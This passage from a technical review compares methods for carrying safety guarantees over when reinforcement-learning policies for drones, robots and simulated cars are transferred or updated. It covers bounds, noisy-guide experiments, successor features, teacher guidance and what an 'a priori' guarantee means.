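The proof adds up the tracking errors. An initial error of e₀ shrinks to ae₀ after one step, a²e₀ after two and so on, so these errors total at most e₀/(1 − a). Each change in the command leaves a similar series of errors, which together add at most bD/(1 − a). Multiplying the total error by L gives an upper limit on the probability that the two machines ever behave differently. The full machine can break a safety rule that the simplified one would have kept only if they do.

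With δ = 0.01, L = 0.005, e₀ = 1 degree, b = 0.2 and D = 20 degrees, the drone stays safe with probability at least 0.94 if half the error remains after each step. If a slower controller leaves 90 percent of the error, this lower bound falls to 0.74. With the faster controller but ten times as much change in the commands, it is 0.58. The bound on the loss of safety grows linearly with how much the drone manoeuvres, whereas the ratio bound grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

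The weak point is L, which for a Gaussian disturbance such as gusts of wind is inversely proportional to the size of the disturbance. L is therefore very large for an almost noise-free machine. With no noise at all, even the smallest error produces the maximum total variation distance between next positions, so no finite L exists. The paper calls its assumption mild and generally met in practice, and its quadrotor simulations support the link between good tracking and safety. But the theorem covers one policy on a more complex machine, and δ and D would have to be estimated again after every policy update.

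### Training a policy to withstand different physics

Engineers can also prepare a policy for changes they do not know in detail. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a guide policy to move around safely in a simulator or laboratory, without any reward for the eventual task. The guide then protects a second policy, the student, while the student learns that task. The method assumes that all dynamics relevant to safety are the same where the guide trains and where the student learns.

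*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) drops this assumption. Its theorem requires that both tasks have the same actions and that there is a mapping from target states to source states that loses no information about future cost. The possible target dynamics must also lie within some finite distance of each other. If the target's cost limit is at least as high as the source's, then there is a radius r such that any policy that is safe in the source task under all dynamics within distance r is also safe in the target task.

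The proof sets r to the largest distance between the source dynamics and any possible target dynamics. Every possible target then lies within r of the source, so the theorem follows almost by definition. Engineers can't learn from it how large r is or whether any policy is safe for all dynamics within that distance. If they measure distance by total variation, for example, the finite-distance condition always holds because the distance cannot exceed 1. But r could then be 1, and the policy would have to be safe under any dynamics.

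Zubia and colleagues tried to increase the radius by disturbing the guide's actions during training, either with random noise or with adversarial actions chosen to raise the cost. They also rewarded the guide for varied actions. A formula linking the amount of disturbance to r exists only in special cases, so they tested the effect in simulation. They recorded each guide's expected cost under all 64 combinations of eight robot masses and eight friction values, which ranged from half to one and a half times the originals. The table shows the worst cost. The noise weight is the share of each action that comes from random noise.

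| Source task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise weight 0.23 | Noise weight 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards that change places | 8 | 863 | 91 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles | 25 | 537 | 286 | 859 |

With one hazard, noise made a large difference, and both noisy guides in the table stayed within the limit under all 64 combinations. No other guide did so in any of the three tasks. With five hazards, noise reduced the worst cost to about a ninth of its value without noise, but this was still more than ten times the limit. In the hardest task, a noise weight of 0.29 was worse than no noise. Zubia and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about the best noise level because they report costs for one batch of guides.

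They then trained students on the five-hazard task, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction. Students trained with the noisy guide incurred almost no excess cost from the start. But a robust guide does not always protect a student well. One guide that had stayed within the limit in the single-hazard task guided students exceptionally poorly under some combinations of mass and friction.

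One reason may be that the guide takes over only after the student incurs the first cost. The guide then acts for the rest of the episode and can prevent further cost, but a violation probability already counts the first contact as a failure. The student may also have brought the robot into a state from which no guide can recover. Zubia and colleagues saw this risk mainly with deterministic students, which can keep repeating the same bad action.

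Another approach is domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulators with different physics. It is practical, but the resulting policies can still be unsafe. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with pessimism about safety and presents the result as a scalable method with provable guarantees for transferring policies from simulation to reality.

### Old policies as components and as teachers

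If the dynamics stay the same, engineers can sometimes calculate the effect of a new reward or hazard without new runs. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes rewards and safety constraints as weighted sums of shared features. Suppose two features record whether a robot is on the left or the right patch of floor. An old policy spends an expected 0.5 discounted steps on the left patch and 0.1 on the right, and these expected totals are its successor features. If the hazard moves from the left patch to the right, the policy's expected cost falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

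In each state, the method compares several old policies and takes the action with the highest value of reward plus λ times safety, where λ sets the importance of safety in the new task. Feng and colleagues prove that their procedure for estimating λ converges to the best value for mixtures of the old policies, provided some mixture satisfies the new constraint.

The other theorem limits how far the combined value of reward and safety can fall short of the best possible. The gap is smaller when the new task resembles an old one and when the estimate of λ is accurate. But a limit on the combined value doesn't limit the loss of safety. With λ = 2, a policy that gains 4 units of reward and loses 2 units of safety keeps the same combined value. The evidence that the method is safer comes from experiments in a grid world and on two simulated robots, where it visited unsafe states less often than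 the alternatives.

An old policy can also act as a teacher. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains cars to change lanes on a simulated highway, with a safety cost that rises as the gap to another car shrinks. With a threshold of two seconds, a car at 25 metres per second needs a gap of 50 metres, and a gap of 30 metres gives a cost of 0.4. The teacher takes control when the cost passes a limit that depends on how safely the student has driven recently. This can happen before a crash, whereas Zubia and colleagues' guide takes over only at the first recorded cost.

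Huang and colleagues' method reduced the share of runs with a crash by 75 percent and raised average speed by 6.9 percent, compared with a version of PPO that penalises safety costs. They also derive bounds, but these limit how far the return can differ from the teacher's, not the probability of a crash. The 75 percent reduction is relative, so it would be the same whether the share of runs with a crash fell from 4 percent to 1 percent or from 0.04 percent to 0.01 percent.

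### Which method covers which change

The methods cover different kinds of change, and some of their theorems do not concern safety. In the table, "new hazards" means hazards that were absent or elsewhere when the base policy ran.

| Method | New reward | Changed dynamics | New hazards | Whose safety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound, Cloete and colleagues | Yes | Only with a known ratio limit | If engineers can mark them in the old record | Downstream | Theorem on violation probability |
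| Torque limits, Held and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by measuring again | If the robot detects the damage | Downstream | Estimate under simplifying assumptions, and measurements |
| SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues | Yes | Allowed, but without downstream safety | No | Source | Theorem on the most probable action |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | If B allows for them | If the cost includes them | Downstream | Theorem on expected cost |
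| Noisy guide, Zubia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If the sensors detect them | Downstream | Theorem that a radius exists, and measurements |
| Cascade theorem | No | Simplified to full machine | No | Downstream | Theorem on the probability of staying safe |
| Successor features, Feng and colleagues | Yes | No | If the features describe them | Downstream | Theorem on combined value, and measurements of safety |
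| Teacher guidance, Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tested with different traffic | Downstream | Theorem on return, and measurements of safety |

Every "if" in the column for new hazards is a condition that requires information the base policy's record alone does not provide. If someone puts a box on the robot's usual path and nobody tells the engineers, none of these methods can guarantee beforehand that the robot will avoid it. Sensors may help, but only if the policy has learned how to respond to what they detect.

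### Four meanings of "a priori guarantee"

Cloete and colleagues write that engineers know their bound before they train the new policy, while Anisimov and colleagues deny that such methods can give a priori guarantees. These claims may be compatible, because "a priori" can have at least four meanings here. It can mean that engineers can compute the guarantee before the new policy runs, that they need no test episodes to compute it, that the guarantee is certain rather than probable, or that it is tight enough to act on.

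| Meaning | Ratio bound | Torque limits | SafeAdapt, source task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the new policy runs | Yes | One update ahead | Yes |
| Needs no test episodes | No | No | Yes, given complete labels |
| Certain | No | No | Yes, if the labels are correct |
| Tight enough to act on | For small changes over short episodes | Depends on its assumptions | Yes, if training can succeed inside the box |

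The ratio bound is "a priori" in the ordinary sense, because once engineers have measured ε and chosen α and T, they can calculate the limit before training starts. So the claim by Cloete and colleagues is correct, provided that the dynamics and starting states stay the same. Taken literally, the statement by Anisimov and colleagues is wrong about this method, and their own comparison of methods lists it as giving a formal guarantee. Their discussion of earlier work criticizes that guarantee more fairly, describing it as probabilistic and vacuous for long episodes.

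Anisimov and colleagues are right if "a priori" means with certainty or without test episodes, because the ratio bound depends on a random sample of base episodes. But they also write that users must run resource-intensive evaluations of the updated policy. Under the ratio bound, users run this kind of evaluation on the base policy, and it covers every later policy within the limit.

In practice, though, the ratio bound is often too loose to be useful. In the wheeled-robot experiment, the largest gains in speed came at values of α for which the bound was vacuous, so only episodes run with the new policy provided any evidence of safety. Engineers who want a change that large have to test the new policy, as Anisimov and colleagues claim.

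The claim better fits the method of Held and colleagues, which predicts risk only one update ahead. Over 100 updates, the robot has to run 100 policies to obtain the measurements for these predictions, so the engineers could not have computed the final risk at the start.

SafeAdapt needs no test episodes because it is given a list of unsafe actions instead. That list would have to include turning into the doorway in the staircase building but not in the storeroom building. Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often identify forbidden actions without knowing the full dynamics. This is reasonable for a visible hole in a grid world, but identifying forbidden actions is much harder when a robot drives on an unfamiliar floor.

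SafeAdapt's certificate also covers only the source task. The ratio bound can protect that task too, which Anisimov and colleagues overlook when they write that the ratio method doesn't address forgetting. If the new policy stays within a factor of α of the base policy in every state, its risk in the source environment is at most ε × α^T, even if engineers trained it in another environment. SafeAdapt has the advantage on the source task because its guarantee is certain and allows much larger changes to the policy.

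The value of this advantage depends on whether the robot will return to the source task and can recognise it. With a task indicator like the one in the Frozen Lake experiments, engineers could keep both networks and run each on its own lake, which would preserve the old behaviour without a certificate. SafeAdapt is more useful when a single network has to handle both tasks, for instance because the robot lacks the memory for two or cannot reliably tell which task it faces. If it cannot tell the tasks apart, the certified box may leave less room to learn the new one.
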